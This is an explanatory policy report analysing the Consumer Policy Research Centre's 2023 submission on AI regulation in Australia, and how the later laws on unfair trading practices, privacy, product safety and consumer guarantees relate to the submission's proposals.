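# The Consumer Policy Research Centre's 2023 submission on safe and responsible AI in Australia

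## The consultation and the submission's central argument

The Consumer Policy Research Centre's *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* is a 14-page submission to the Australian Government about protecting consumers when businesses use artificial intelligence. The centre (CPRC), a not-for-profit consumer policy think tank, wrote it in July 2023 for a public consultation by the federal Department of Industry, Science and Resources (DISR). Australia had no AI-specific statute at the time, and the government was asking whether it needed one. CPRC argued that most of the danger to consumers came through gaps in general consumer and privacy law, and that the government should close those gaps first and add a few binding rules for AI.

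### The 2023 consultation

DISR opened the consultation on 1 June 2023 with a discussion paper of the same title. In *Safe and responsible AI*, the minister, Ed Husic, said at the launch that Australia already had some safeguards and should consider whether they were fit for purpose. The paper's 20 questions, which the law firm Cornwalls reprinted in *Mind the Gap*, ranged from definitions to outright bans. Several concerned a "risk-based approach", under which duties grow with the harm a use of AI could do. DISR counted even simple rules-based algorithms as AI, along with neural networks. According to the Australian Government, however, the paper was not intended to cover the labour market, intellectual property, national security or purely military uses.

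Answers were due on 26 July, but the consultation ran until 4 August, according to the Australian Government's *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response* (2024). The Department of Industry, Science and Resources received 510 submissions and published 448, according to its *Published responses*. About a fifth came from people writing in a personal capacity, the largest single group. CPRC's submission is dated 27 July. It addresses seven of the 20 questions and spends about half its pages on one of them, about the AI risks that Australia's existing rules don't cover.

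That question mattered because the discussion paper relied heavily on existing law. Mellis and Thomas (2023) reported in *An AI balancing act* that the paper pointed to both general laws, which apply to AI depending on how it is used, and sector-specific laws, such as the rules for software in medical devices. The federal government also had a voluntary ethics framework of eight principles, dating from 2019.

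CPRC dates from 2016. The Victorian Government funded its work at the time of the submission. Chandni Gupta, its deputy chief executive and digital policy director, was the contact author. The centre's *Media Hub* carries releases up to August 2026, and its *About* page lists deceptive AI practices among its research subjects.

### What the general law already covered

The Australian Consumer Law (ACL) is a schedule to the Competition and Consumer Act 2010 and applies in every state and territory. Its rules are technology-neutral, so they bind a business whatever tools it uses. The discussion paper for the Australian Treasury's *Review of AI and the Australian Consumer Law* (2024) summarises them. A business must not mislead or deceive, whether by making a false claim or by leaving out relevant information. It must not act unconscionably, meaning against good conscience, though the Treasury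 cautions that it is "not enough for the conduct to be unfair". A term in a standard-form contract, which the customer cannot negotiate, is void if it creates a significant imbalance between the parties, goes beyond what the business needs to protect its legitimate interests, and would cause detriment.

Other parts of the ACL concern the goods and services themselves. Consumer guarantees are automatic rights that a business cannot exclude. Goods must be of acceptable quality and fit for any purpose the buyer has disclosed, and businesses must provide services with due care and skill. A buyer whose purchase fails a guarantee can claim a remedy such as a repair, replacement or refund, though regulators do not resolve individual disputes. Manufacturers are liable for losses caused by safety defects in their goods. The government can also ban or recall unsafe products and set mandatory safety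 standards, but as of October 2024 it had set no standards specifically for AI-enabled goods.

The Privacy Act 1988 governs what organisations may do with personal information, including using it to train an AI system. DLA Piper's *AI in Australia* (2023) reports that the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, the privacy regulator, determined that the facial recognition company Clearview AI had breached the Act by scraping people's biometric information from the internet. The regulator ordered Clearview to stop and to destroy the information it held. The Act can therefore restrict AI companies, but on CPRC's reading it protects people mainly through notice and consent. On this reading, a business may use data once it has told the person and the person has agreed, and the agreement may be part of long terms and conditions.

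### General law first

CPRC was worried about AI tools that make predictions about people in ways that leave them worse off, pool data to shut people out of products and services, or target people's vulnerabilities for profit. It also objected to tools that leave customers uninformed about what they see and what they pay, and to the lack of support for anyone who seeks redress. All of this is business conduct towards customers, and a firm could do much of it with a customer database and a few fixed rules, although AI lets it do so at greater scale. The Australian Treasury took much the same view a year later, writing that AI had so far amplified existing risks by entering traditional goods and services.

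CPRC then argued that general law fails to forbid much of this conduct. It overstated this when it wrote that there were "currently no safeguards" against businesses using such tools. A business whose chatbot gives customers false information may be misleading them in the ordinary legal sense. Treasury gives a Canadian example, in which Air Canada had to give a grieving passenger a partial refund after its chatbot misdescribed the airline's bereavement travel policy. Anti-discrimination law, as DLA Piper noted, offers a remedy where an AI-driven process disadvantages somebody over a protected attribute. CPRC also agreed that the ACL applies to business use of AI. Its argument holds in a narrower form. In 2023 a business could still treat a customer badly if it misled nobody, stayed short of unconscionable conduct and held the customer's formal consent, because neither statute had a general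 rule against unfair treatment.

Official bodies appear to have since disagreed with this part of the argument. The Productivity Commission, the federal government's economic advisory body, called many potential AI harms "old wine in new bottles" and thought existing laws dealt with them adequately. The Australian Treasury's *Review of AI and the Australian Consumer Law* concluded in October 2025 that the ACL, together with other laws, can still protect consumers of AI goods and services.

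The Productivity Commission disagrees with CPRC, while the Treasury disagrees less than it appears to. In its 2024 discussion paper, the Treasury asked whether the ACL protects buyers of AI-enabled goods and services to the same extent as buyers of traditional ones, and it put the fundamental principles of consumer law out of scope. CPRC's complaint was that the ACL protected everybody too little, so a finding that AI customers fare about as well as other customers does not refute it. The government also did not treat the review as a reason to leave the general law alone. In its 3 October release on the review, the Australian Treasury (2025) also pointed to moves to ban unfair trading practices and strengthen consumer guarantees.

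CPRC foresaw three problems if Parliament wrote AI-only rules while the general law stayed weak. Consumers would find the system hard to navigate. Businesses whose systems span the whole organisation would have to comply with several frameworks at once. And "rogue businesses" could practise regulatory arbitrage by arranging their activities to fall under the weaker of two sets of rules. For example, if a statute forbade insurers to use AI to identify customers who never shop around and charge them more, an insurer could get nearly the same result from a short list of hand-written rules and argue that the statute did not apply. Under a general ban on unfair trading, the insurer would gain nothing by switching methods.

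The scope for that manoeuvre depends on how AI is defined, and respondents to the consultation disagreed about the definition. UNSW Allens Hub (2023), a university research group, questioned whether the law needed to define AI at all, since any definition tends to go out of date. CPRC similarly noted that drafters in the European Union and Thailand had to reconsider their proposed AI rules after ChatGPT appeared. These cases are decent evidence that rules tied to a technology age quickly, but they do not count strongly against having an AI statute, because the EU revised its draft and passed it in 2024.

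CPRC's example was the Consumer Data Right, a federal scheme that lets customers direct a business such as their bank to share their data with another provider. The scheme has its own privacy framework, but CPRC objected, as it first had to the Treasury in 2021, that the framework's rights apply only within the scheme. Once the scheme expanded to let data pass to businesses outside it, customers whose data left the scheme had only the general law to protect them and faced a higher risk of misuse, breaches and identity theft.

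The example shows why a special regime needs a sound general law around it. A customer's bank records can have two levels of protection, depending on who holds the copy, and few customers would know which one applied. The example is weaker evidence of arbitrage, since CPRC named no business that had moved data out of the scheme to escape its rules. Nor does it show that the special regime did harm, because customers inside the scheme had rights that they would otherwise have lacked. The boundaries also differ, since data crosses the boundary of the Consumer Data Right when somebody transfers it, whereas a definition or risk category would determine what an AI statute covered. The example supports raising the general standard, with or without special rules above it.

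CPRC asked for five economy-wide reforms, meaning changes that would bind every business whether or not it used AI:

- Parliament should prohibit unfair trading, so that a business could break the law by exploiting its customers even when it had misled nobody.
- It should reform the Privacy Act so that protection no longer rests on notice and consent.
- It should add a general safety provision to the law, making companies responsible for the safety of products and services before they sell them.
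- The government should give regulators the resources to look for harm in digital markets instead of waiting for complaints.
- People who suffer digital harms should have a clear route to help, possibly through a digital ombudsman.

None of these proposals is specific to AI, and CPRC had argued for most of them before the consultation began. It was probably using the AI debate to press an existing agenda, but that is a weak objection to the proposals, because the submission argues that AI makes old gaps in the law more harmful. Timing is a more difficult problem, because the ban on unfair trading, which headed the list, did not pass Parliament until 2026. A government that refused to write AI rules until the general law was fixed would have waited a long time.

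### CHOICE and the case for AI legislation

CHOICE, a member-funded consumer advocacy group, made similar complaints but put more weight on new law. Its *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia* (2023), lodged in August, asked for economy-wide AI legislation that would classify uses by risk, restrict or prohibit the high-risk ones, and require AI systems to be safe, fair, reliable, transparent and accountable. It also asked for an AI Commissioner to enforce the legislation, with power to investigate, intervene in the market and seek civil and criminal penalties. Businesses running high-risk systems would have to give the commissioner impact assessments, and details would go on a public register.

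CHOICE and CPRC both worried about loopholes. CHOICE feared that businesses would design their practices to fall outside sector-specific laws, and that new areas such as health and financial technology would not be covered. It proposed a single AI statute instead. CPRC's plan was based on the Australian Consumer Law, which covers the whole economy, so CHOICE's objection to sector-specific laws largely doesn't apply to it. CHOICE blurred this distinction by listing the unfair trading ban and the safety provision among measures for "sector-specific risks". Its statute would also need a legal definition of AI, which CHOICE wanted to be technology-neutral and future-proof. Such a definition is hard to draft for a law about one technology, and it would bring back the boundary between AI and other technology that CPRC was trying to avoid.

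DLA Piper gave a better reason for AI-specific law. It observed that existing rules mostly deal with harm after somebody has suffered it, and that a person refused a home loan by an algorithm had no legislated right to ask how the system reached its decision. Without that information, the person can hardly detect bias, let alone prove it. Even a well-drafted ban on unfair trading would not solve this by itself, because somebody still has to discover the unfairness. CHOICE's impact assessments address the problem directly, while CPRC's safety provision and its call for proactive regulators address part of it.

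CPRC and CHOICE both used the title "AI Commissioner", but for different jobs. CPRC expected every regulator to learn how AI worked in its own field, and saw value in a government-funded expert role or body to spread knowledge and coordinate between them. It based this on a proposal from the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney. *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (Davis, Farthing and Santow, 2023) set out the institute's proposal, in which the commissioner would give independent advice to government and regulators, and guidance to industry and others, whereas CHOICE wanted an enforcer. The institute's paper also took a position between the two groups on legislation. It favoured technology-neutral law as the default, a search for gaps in that law, and then an Australian AI Act as a framework.

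CPRC and CHOICE agreed on much more than they disagreed on. CHOICE endorsed CPRC's approach by name, calling stronger data protections and consumer rights critical to regulating AI. It asked for the same unfair trading ban and general safety provision, as well as a modern Privacy Act, and cited a CPRC proposal as a parallel for its commissioner's intervention powers. Neither group trusted businesses to regulate themselves, and both accepted a risk-based approach if it was compulsory. CHOICE said its AI statute would complement existing law, and that the new consumer rights should not copy or replace those in the ACL.

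CPRC wrote that "some AI specific regulation is needed". At a minimum, it wanted businesses to label their use of AI and disclose how they had established it. It also asked for AI systems to be assessed before release. This position doesn't fit neatly into the division that the Australian Government described in its interim response, where industry groups preferred to strengthen existing laws while consumer and academic groups were more likely to want new laws or an AI Act. CPRC was a consumer group that put existing law first, but it wanted new prohibitions backed by penalties, while the industry groups had in mind amendments or regulatory guidance. The law firm HSF Kramer read a sample of the published submissions and found that submitters commonly wanted both better general law and targeted AI rules. CPRC wanted both too, and differed from many of them mainly in insisting that general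 law come first.

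## Unfair treatment, manipulation and misuse of data

### A price that misleads nobody

CPRC described a hypothetical supermarket to show what a ban on unfair trading would add. The store's AI pricing tool offers customers different prices based on how they use the store's website and on purchased data about their other online activity. People on very low incomes who don't shop online elsewhere end up paying more for essential items. CPRC wrote that this was not illegal in 2023 and that a well-targeted prohibition could prevent it.

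As a hypothetical example, suppose a weekly basket of groceries would cost everyone $100 if the store had one price. The tool estimates how likely each shopper is to go to a competitor. One shopper has looked at three other grocers' websites this week, so the tool offers her the basket for $95. Another lives on $600 a week and has no record of buying anything online elsewhere, so the tool finds no sign that she compares prices and charges her $108. Over a year she pays $416 more than she would under a single price, and $676 more than the first shopper for the same food. The tool charges this poorer customer more because of her thin browsing history, without having any data on her income.

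None of the main consumer rules of 2023 fits this case well. The second shopper sees $108 on the screen and pays $108, so the store has made no false statement. It has not disclosed how it set the price, but it can be difficult to prove that an omission was misleading, according to a Treasury paper quoted in the Parliamentary Library's *Competition and Consumer Amendment (Unfair Trading Practices) Bill 2026* (2026), a briefing for members of parliament. An extra $8 on groceries probably falls well short of unconscionable conduct, and the rules on unfair contract terms do not apply to an upfront price. A store that advertised the same prices for everyone would break the rules, but only because the advertisement was false.

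The example depends on an assumption about what the tool has learned. Personalised pricing can also favour poorer customers, since people with little money often watch prices closely and a store may have to discount to win them. If the shopper on $600 a week had been the one checking three grocers, she would have got the $95 basket. CPRC also did not name any Australian supermarket that priced this way. Its point still holds, because in 2023 no general rule of consumer law depended on who ended up paying more.

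CPRC had compared unfair trading laws in Europe, the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore. It proposed that Parliament state a broad principle and back it with guidance or a blacklist of banned practices that could grow over time. The principle would cover pricing tools that nobody had foreseen when the law was drafted, and businesses could check the list to see what was banned. Regulators could act before harm became widespread, and quickly stop practices that another country had found unfair. Penalties would have to be large enough to deter, and customers would get meaningful redress. CPRC wanted the law to count damage to mental health as well as financial and reputational loss.

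The submission cited a US investigation as evidence that such a law could work on AI. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection regulator, was investigating OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, for unfair or deceptive practices. The New York Times had reported the investigation two weeks before the date of CPRC's submission, so at that stage the example showed only that the regulator had the power to investigate. It is also an awkward example because the American statute covers deception as well as unfairness, and Australia's regulator could already pursue a chatbot company for misleading the public. A finished case decided on unfairness alone would have been much better evidence.

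### Dark patterns and the question of intent

In its 2023 submission, CPRC criticised businesses that undermine their customers' autonomy and profit from their vulnerabilities, but it did not ask for a ban on manipulative AI. It asked for one in October 2024, in *Proposals paper for introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024), its response to the government's plan for binding AI rules. CPRC wanted Australia to follow the European Union in prohibiting the use of AI for "cognitive behavioural manipulation", among other things.

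CPRC based the request on its research into dark patterns, which are interface designs that steer people towards choices they would not otherwise make. The Treasury's *Protecting consumers from unfair trading practices* (2025), in which officials recommended the new law, describes two main groups. Some designs obstruct customers, for example with a confusing menu that has boxes already ticked. Others pressure them, for example with a countdown timer or a "no" button worded to make them feel guilty.

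According to CPRC, dark patterns had harmed 83% of Australians through lost money, lost control over their privacy or reduced wellbeing. The figure comes from its 2022 report, *Duped by Design*. The Treasury gives narrower results from the report's survey of 2,000 Australians, in which 20% had spent more than they intended, 17% had felt pressured into buying something and 9% had bought something by accident. Those three answers cover at most 46% of respondents, so the 83% must include many people who reported only other harms. The survey also relied on people's own accounts of how designs affected them, and it could not establish what they would have bought from a plainer website.

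Other surveys give very different numbers. In the government's 2023 Australian Consumer Survey, which the Treasury also cites, only 10% of respondents said that an online provider had manipulated their choices, although 23% had seen time limits meant to hurry them. The 10% is probably too low as a measure of manipulation, because tricks work better on people who don't notice them and so can't report them. In 2024, consumer agencies from 26 countries avoided this problem by inspecting how 642 traders marketed subscriptions. They found that 75.7% of the traders used at least one dark pattern. This is good evidence that dark patterns are common, but the agencies didn't measure their effects, and the Treasury accepts that a single dark pattern may do no material harm.

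All this evidence concerns ordinary websites and apps. CPRC's claim that AI will make the harm worse, because it can adapt the pressure to each person, is a plausible prediction. It helps to explain why CPRC objected to the word "purposefully" in the EU's ban on manipulative techniques, which CPRC thought would leave individuals and regulators having to prove intent. If a company lets software test a thousand versions of its cancellation page and keep whichever one loses the fewest subscribers, the winning page may well be the most confusing, even though nobody at the company decided to confuse anyone. A regulator would struggle to prove purpose in that case, but not to prove the effect on customers.

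### The law that starts in July 2027

Parliament passed the Competition and Consumer Amendment (Unfair Trading Practices) Bill on 2 July 2026, and its bans start on 1 July 2027, according to the Treasury Ministers' *Unfair trading tricks and traps to be banned* (2026). CPRC's 2023 AI submission deserves little of the credit, because the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), which enforces the ACL, had argued for years that the law did not cover some harmful practices, and federal, state and territory ministers had agreed to examine the problem in November 2020.

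Two parts of the law are specific. Businesses must show transaction fees alongside the base price, so that customers don't discover them at the checkout. They must also explain subscriptions before people sign up and make them easy to cancel, including online if the customer joined online. The third part is a general prohibition, which DLA Piper's *Australia introduces new unfair trading practices laws, expanded drip pricing protections* (2026) sets out. Conduct breaks it if two things are true:

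- The conduct manipulates a consumer, or unreasonably distorts the environment in which the consumer makes a decision, or is likely to do either.
- It causes the consumer detriment, financial or otherwise, or is likely to.

CPRC did not regard the first draft as a general ban. CPRC's *Unfair trading practices* (2026), a February submission it led for itself and 17 other groups, called the proposal the narrowest in the world compared with UK, US and EU laws. The draft did not state that a business must not act unfairly. It also prohibited only conduct that would "unreasonably manipulate" a customer, and CPRC asked when it would ever be acceptable to manipulate somebody reasonably. The government removed "unreasonably" from that phrase but kept it for distortion, and it did not add a general statement against acting unfairly. CPRC still supported the revised bill, and in May CPRC's *Submission*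 (2026), from the same coalition, urged the Senate to pass it as soon as possible.

So the law does contain a general prohibition that covers any technique a business might use, with or without AI. But it prohibits interfering with people's decisions, and a customer can get an unfair deal without that happening. It would therefore probably not cover the supermarket, at least in the plain form that CPRC described.

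Detriment would be easy to prove, since the second shopper is $416 a year worse off, but manipulation would be much harder. The government's explanatory memorandum, as quoted by DLA Piper, describes manipulation as wrongful interference that changes consumers' behaviour against their interests. Distortion means encouraging transactions that people would otherwise have been unlikely to make, or obstructing something they had decided to do, such as seeking a refund. The shopper wanted groceries and bought them, and the tool changed only the price. The ACCC's best argument would probably be non-disclosure, because the Act lists failure to disclose material information as an example of conduct that may be unfair, and most people would want to know that somebody else was paying $95. That argument would weaken if the store put a clear notice beside each price, though the shopper would still pay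 $108.

The Parliamentary Library reached a similar view of the bill. It found no express ban on personalised pricing and no duty to disclose it, but thought the general prohibition might apply indirectly where a case met the test. The Treasury had considered a rule on "dynamic pricing" and decided against it, because most of those it consulted said the practice was not occurring in Australia and the ACL would already deal with any harm. But the Treasury defined dynamic pricing as a price that changes during a purchase in response to factors such as demand. Its reasons therefore do not address CPRC's example of charging two people different prices because of their browsing histories. CPRC had been one of the few to support a specific rule, and in February 2026 it again asked for obligations on personalised pricing, or at least a date by which the government would consider them.

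CPRC's February submission also described an AI shopping agent that fills a customer's cart with products chosen to bring the total just below the most the customer would pay. The new law seems more likely to cover the agent than the pricing tool, because the agent changes what people buy. A regulator could compare the cart with what the customer asked for and argue that the software steered them into spending more.

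The law matches other parts of CPRC's 2023 design more closely. The regulator can act when detriment is only likely, and non-financial detriment counts, including wasted time and frustration. A company faces a maximum penalty of at least $100 million. The explanatory memorandum describes manipulation as not requiring dishonesty, which matches CPRC's position on intent. However, the Act lacks the evolving blacklist that CPRC and its allies wanted. It has a short list of examples that may be unfair depending on the circumstances. In 2023 they had offered more than 50, and they wanted the government to be able to add others without amending the Act.

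The prohibition also has a large exclusion, financial services and products. It therefore does not cover an insurer that charges more to customers who never shop around, however the insurer identifies them. Financial Newswire's *Call to amend ASIC Act to cover unfair practices* (2026) reports that the Senate committee that examined the bill recommended extending the ban to finance. Ministers say they are exploring closer alignment with the states and the financial regulator. Banks and insurers replied that they already had plenty of overlapping regulation. CPRC answered that none of that regulation replicates an unfair trading ban, and that investment apps could keep using dark patterns that would be illegal in a clothes shop.

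### What business said

Business groups mostly accepted the aim but disputed the need for a general prohibition. The Business Council of Australia's *Submission to Senate Economics Committee* (2026) argued that existing law appeared adequate. Recent cases lend this some support. In December 2025 the ACCC sued the meal companies HelloFresh and Youfoodz over alleged subscription traps, using the ACL as it stood. But Mallesons' *Unfair trading practices* (2026) explains that the regulator alleged the companies had misled customers, in part by telling them they could easily cancel. A company that made cancelling just as hard but made no claims about it would be harder to pursue. The cases show that the old law covered some subscription traps, but not whether it covered those that involved no false statement.

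Retailers worried more about vagueness. The Australian Retail Council's *Competition and Consumer Amendment (Unfair Trading Practices) Bill 2026* (2026) noted that no precedent explained what "manipulates" meant. It asked for the wording to be changed to "unfairly manipulates" and for a requirement that detriment be "material". Retailers feared the law could catch ordinary practices such as loyalty schemes, personalised offers and accurate stock warnings. This concern is fair given the high maximum penalty. The explanatory memorandum partly addresses it by excluding legitimate, reasonable or generally accepted marketing, and the government has funded the ACCC to write guidance before the law starts.

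CPRC thought an exclusion for generally accepted practices was dangerous. It argued that a few technology companies supply similar tools to most businesses, so an unfair practice can spread quickly and then seem normal. The courts will have to decide how much weight to give common practice, and AI pricing could be an early test if many stores adopt it before July 2027.

The Business Council also objected to the cost. Official estimates put the general prohibition at $93.8 million a year and the whole package at $123.2 million, with small businesses bearing 84% of the total. The total is modest for an entire economy, but the share borne by small businesses is a stronger objection, since a corner shop has no compliance department and is unlikely to use an AI pricing tool.

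### Why consent does so little

The supermarket needs data to set its prices, so CPRC next criticised privacy law. It objected to notice and consent because people "decide once" whether to share their data and may live with the consequences for the rest of their lives. The business knows far more than they do about what the data is worth and how an AI system could use it. The agreement can also include permission to combine the data with information from elsewhere.

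CPRC gives the example of renting, where letting agents increasingly require applicants to use a digital tool that collects a lot of sensitive personal information. A third party's AI may then score the applicants' eligibility. Applicants usually can't choose a different agent for a given property, so they can refuse consent only by giving up the home. Better notices would not help much, because renters who read them in full would still face the same choice.

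CPRC wanted to shift responsibility to businesses through what amounts to a best-interests duty. Every business would have to assess how it collects and uses data and ensure that the results are fair, safe and "in the interests of their customers and the community". The rental agent, or the company behind the scoring tool, would have to justify a renter's score before using it, and could not rely on the renter having ticked a box. CPRC also wanted strong privacy settings by default and a wider definition of identifiable information. The wider definition matters in the supermarket case because a store that knows a shopper only as a device with a browsing history might argue that it holds no personal information about her.

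A best-interests duty is hard to apply. If ten people apply for one flat, no scoring system can serve the interests of all ten. The agent's paying customer is the landlord, so a duty towards "customers" might not protect the renter at all. A workable rule would probably have to cover the quality of the decision, such as whether the data was accurate and relevant to paying the rent. CPRC's minimum request avoids some of these problems. It would bar businesses from any use of data that would very probably hurt people, even if the customer had agreed to it.

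To show public support, CPRC cited its March 2023 national survey, *Not a Fair Trade*. Only 15% of Australians felt businesses were doing enough to protect their privacy in how they collect, share and use personal information. Most (83%) believed businesses should not collect and use personal information in a way that harms them or others, and 70% thought businesses should collect or use it only if this was in the person's best interest and unlikely to cause harm.

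The 15% figure is informative because it shows widespread distrust of current practice. The 83% figure adds very little, since almost everyone would oppose being harmed. The 70% figure comes closest to supporting a best-interests duty, but the statement combines two conditions and, as CPRC reports it, includes no trade-off. People might answer differently if the duty meant losing a discount or a free service. The Treasury notes that some customers benefit from offers aimed at their needs, and a wine seller's association told it that it was reasonable to guide customers using tastes they had volunteered. A survey of attitudes also cannot show how often businesses misuse data or whether a new duty would stop them.

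Privacy law has since changed, but not in the way CPRC most wanted. In October 2024, while the changes were before Parliament, CPRC complained that the law would still rely on notice and consent. The Privacy and Other Legislation Amendment Act 2024, which passed that November, gave people a right to sue over serious invasions of privacy, but it did not include a best-interests duty or a "fair and reasonable" test for the handling of personal information. The government had accepted the test in principle in 2023, and it would have applied even where the customer had consented.

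The Act's main provision on automated decisions takes effect on 10 December 2026. If an organisation uses a computer program to make, or substantially help to make, decisions that could significantly affect people's rights or interests, its privacy policy must describe the kinds of decisions and the kinds of personal information involved. A renter may learn that software scores applicants, but the provision gives her no right to see her score or to have a person reconsider it. The supermarket might not have to disclose even that, because it could argue that $8 on a basket of groceries is not a significant effect.

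## Product safety, redress and enforcement

Renters who learn that software scored their applications still need someone who can help them. CPRC proposed four changes for these renters and for buyers of faulty or dangerous products: a duty to sell only safe products, penalties for businesses that refuse remedies, an ombudsman for digital disputes and a power to pause harmful uses of data. None of the four was law as of mid-2026, but the penalties were closest because ministers had agreed to introduce them.

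### A duty to sell safe products

Australia has no broad law against selling unsafe products, as ChannelNews' *ACCC Calls For Tougher Product Safety Rules For Online Marketplaces* notes. The government relies instead on the ACL's standards, bans and recalls. CPRC thought standards were far too slow for AI and gave the example of button batteries, coin-shaped cells that can fatally burn a child who swallows one. The first Australian safety campaign on button batteries ran in 2012, the ACCC released a national strategy in 2016, and the government introduced mandatory standards in 2020 that took effect in 2022.

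At present, people report injuries, officials study them, the minister makes a standard and sellers then have time to adapt. A general safety provision would instead make sellers responsible for safety from the start. Under the British version, which the Australian Treasury summarises, producers and distributors must sell only products that carry no risk, or the minimum risk compatible with their use, in normal or reasonably foreseeable conditions. A company that sold a toy with a loose battery cover in 2013 could have broken such a law years before a battery standard existed. The regulator would still usually find the toy after it went on sale, since the provision doesn't require official approval in advance. The provision would therefore keep unsafe products off the market only if sellers feared the penalty enough to test their products first.

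CPRC argues for the safety provision in this part of the submission, but the summary box above it gives more funding for regulators as the solution, in the same words as the box on enforcement. This looks like a copying error, because the provision is in the submission's opening list of priorities.

One slow case doesn't show that standards always take a decade, and the government made it easier in 2024 to adopt overseas standards. That will help little with AI products that no other country has standards for yet. The minister can also order a recall whenever goods may injure someone, even if the danger isn't imminent. But the Treasury accepts that these recalls take a lot of resources and suit only the most serious cases. No Australian recall has yet been based on a risk of psychological injury, the main worry with a chatbot that encourages self-harm.

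The proposal is weakest on software. A 2021 study for the UK's product safety office found that the British rules neither expressly included nor excluded software, which left doubt about products that change after sale through updates or by learning from use. Australia's product safety regime also applies to goods, and a chatbot sold by subscription may be a service. A provision copied from Britain might therefore cover a talking toy's battery but not what the toy tells a child. CPRC didn't address this in 2023. In November 2024 it joined CHOICE and four other consumer groups in asking for a definition of "safe" that covers AI-related risks and binds the whole AI supply chain.

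The idea is much older than the AI debate. A 2017 official report on the ACL recommended a general product safety provision, according to Mallesons' *Australia's product safety laws play catch up with online marketplaces*. In June 2026, CHOICE asked for one again in *Delivering Danger*, its formal complaint to the ACCC about online marketplaces. The ACCC now supports exploring the idea. In July 2026, ministers made a review of product safety law, including general safety protections, a priority for reform, according to PPC Land's *ACCC declines to probe marketplace sellers CHOICE flagged in complaint*. The federal government was consulting by September. The Australian Retail Council backed the consultation but wanted any new rules to bind overseas sellers too, according to Kelly's *Retail body targets ultra-cheap platform safety gaps* (2026).

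Officials are still making rules one product at a time. In *Protecting Australians from unsafe e-bikes* (2026), Treasury Ministers announced a November consultation on a standard for e-bikes. The ACCC estimates that e-bike injuries and deaths cost at least $28 million a year. Standards also need to be enforced. In May 2026, four years after the battery rules took effect, the ACCC sued Amazon over children's unicorn backpacks that allegedly lacked the required battery warnings. It was the regulator's first Federal Court case against an online marketplace over product safety law.

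### Penalties for refusing a remedy

CPRC found two gaps in the consumer guarantees, the automatic rights to a repair, replacement or refund. None of the guarantees dealt specifically with software inside a product or with updates to that software. A business also faced no civil penalty for refusing a remedy, so a court could usually do no more than order it to provide the remedy it already owed.

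The ACL already closes part of the software gap because it counts computer software as goods, which must be of acceptable quality. But it has no express rule on how long a manufacturer must keep supplying updates, which matters when, for example, a smart lock still turns but is no longer secure. The Cyber Security Act 2024 partly addresses this. It lets the minister impose security standards on smart devices, under which manufacturers must state how long they will support a product.

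The lack of penalties is a bigger problem because it can make refusing refunds profitable. Suppose a retailer sells 1,000 faulty smart speakers at $150 each. Refunding everyone costs $150,000. If the retailer refuses everyone and only 50 customers go to a tribunal and win, it pays $7,500, plus its costs in those cases. This puts retailers that follow the law at a disadvantage.

Few customers go to a tribunal, and Treasury's *Improving consumer guarantees and supplier indemnification provisions under the Australian Consumer Law* (2025) explains why. The standard fee for a consumer case in New South Wales is $62, which can be more than the price of the product. People reported spending an average of 13 hours on a guarantee problem. A used-car complaint in Victoria can involve more than 60 steps and take up to two years, according to CPRC research that Treasury cites.

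CPRC also reported that 42% of Victorians had experienced at least one guarantee problem. The submission did not give the sample size, the time period or the seriousness of the problems. The figure also doesn't show how often businesses wrongly refuse a remedy, which is the conduct penalties would punish. The national survey that the Treasury uses is slightly more useful here because it measures unresolved problems. In 2023, it found that 61% of consumers had had a problem with a purchase in the previous two years. Of those consumers, 31% had not yet resolved it, though some may have had no legal claim.

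Business representatives objected to penalties because people can honestly disagree about how the law applies, such as whether a fault is a "major failure" that entitles the buyer to choose a refund. Some wanted education instead, but the ACCC answered that educating consumers had done very little to change how businesses behaved. The Treasury recommended economy-wide penalties in line with those for misleading conduct, and responded to the objection by proposing a clearer definition of major failure. It also proposed that a buyer should not have to prove a fault that appears within 30 days, and that a business could reduce the refund on goods that had worked well for a substantial time.

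The Treasury puts the net benefit at $5.3 billion over ten years. This estimate warrants some caution because it comes from an unpublished Deloitte analysis of December 2020, which the Treasury adjusted for inflation without updating the evidence.

Penalties for refusing remedies would help most with AI products whose faults are obvious. The Treasury gives the example of an AI vacuum cleaner that fails to turn and damages the furniture. The owner has to show that it malfunctioned, but doesn't have to find the error in its code, so CPRC's claim that using the guarantees for AI harms is "next to impossible" is too strong. The claim is more convincing for a shopper who buys something unsuitable on an AI assistant's advice. She may need technical evidence to win damages, or she may never realise that the advice was bad, in which case she wouldn't ask for a remedy and the penalties wouldn't help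 her.

Consumer ministers agreed to the change in November 2025, and the Treasury then had to draft the law and consult on it again. In June, Treasury Ministers' *Address to the National Consumer Congress, Sydney* (2026) still described the penalties as something the reforms would introduce. According to the same speech, the ACCC received more than 38,000 reports about consumer guarantees in 2025, up from about 28,000 in 2023.

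### A digital ombudsman

Australians can take a disputed electricity or phone bill to an independent ombudsman. CPRC pointed out that there was no equivalent service for digital products. Online marketplaces made the problem worse by describing themselves as only helping others to supply goods, and leaving buyers to pursue sellers who might be overseas.

Suppose a marketplace's AI assistant tells a customer that a charger fits her e-bike, but it doesn't. The overseas seller ignores her emails, and the marketplace says it sold her nothing. A tribunal might help, but she would have to work out whom to sue and get the evidence. Under the scheme CPRC and its partners described in 2024, the ombudsman could require the marketplace to hand over its records, decide who was responsible and award compensation. It would pass complaints outside its remit to the right regulator.

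CPRC was more tentative in 2023. It asked the government to finish a scoping study of the disputes people were having, and said only that there "may be merit" in a digital ombudsman. As evidence, it cited its *Not a Fair Trade* survey, which found that 50% of Australians did not know where to seek help over a company's handling of their data. That finding supports publicising existing services almost as well, because the privacy regulator already accepts complaints about personal information and some of those people needed to hear about it. The marketplace example is better evidence for a new body.

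Deciding what a digital ombudsman should cover is difficult because nearly every bank, insurer and phone company now deals with its customers through software. Existing ombudsmen already handle many complaints about these companies, so a scheme for "all facets of a digital experience", as CPRC put it, would constantly overlap with them. The ACCC's 2022 proposal was easier to define because it covered complaints against digital platforms. Even a narrow scheme would need power over companies with no Australian office. Guardrail 7 of the government's 2024 proposals would have made businesses give people a way to challenge AI decisions, but a company judging complaints about itself can't replace an independent ombudsman, which the government has not created.

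### A pause while the regulator investigates

All these remedies depend on someone noticing the harm, so CPRC wanted regulators to look for problems themselves. It proposed a "privacy safety regime" modelled on two existing powers. The financial regulator can restrict a product that is likely to cause consumers significant detriment, even when the seller has broken no law, and the government can ban unsafe goods. The privacy regulator would be able to ban a data-based system, or pause it during an investigation.

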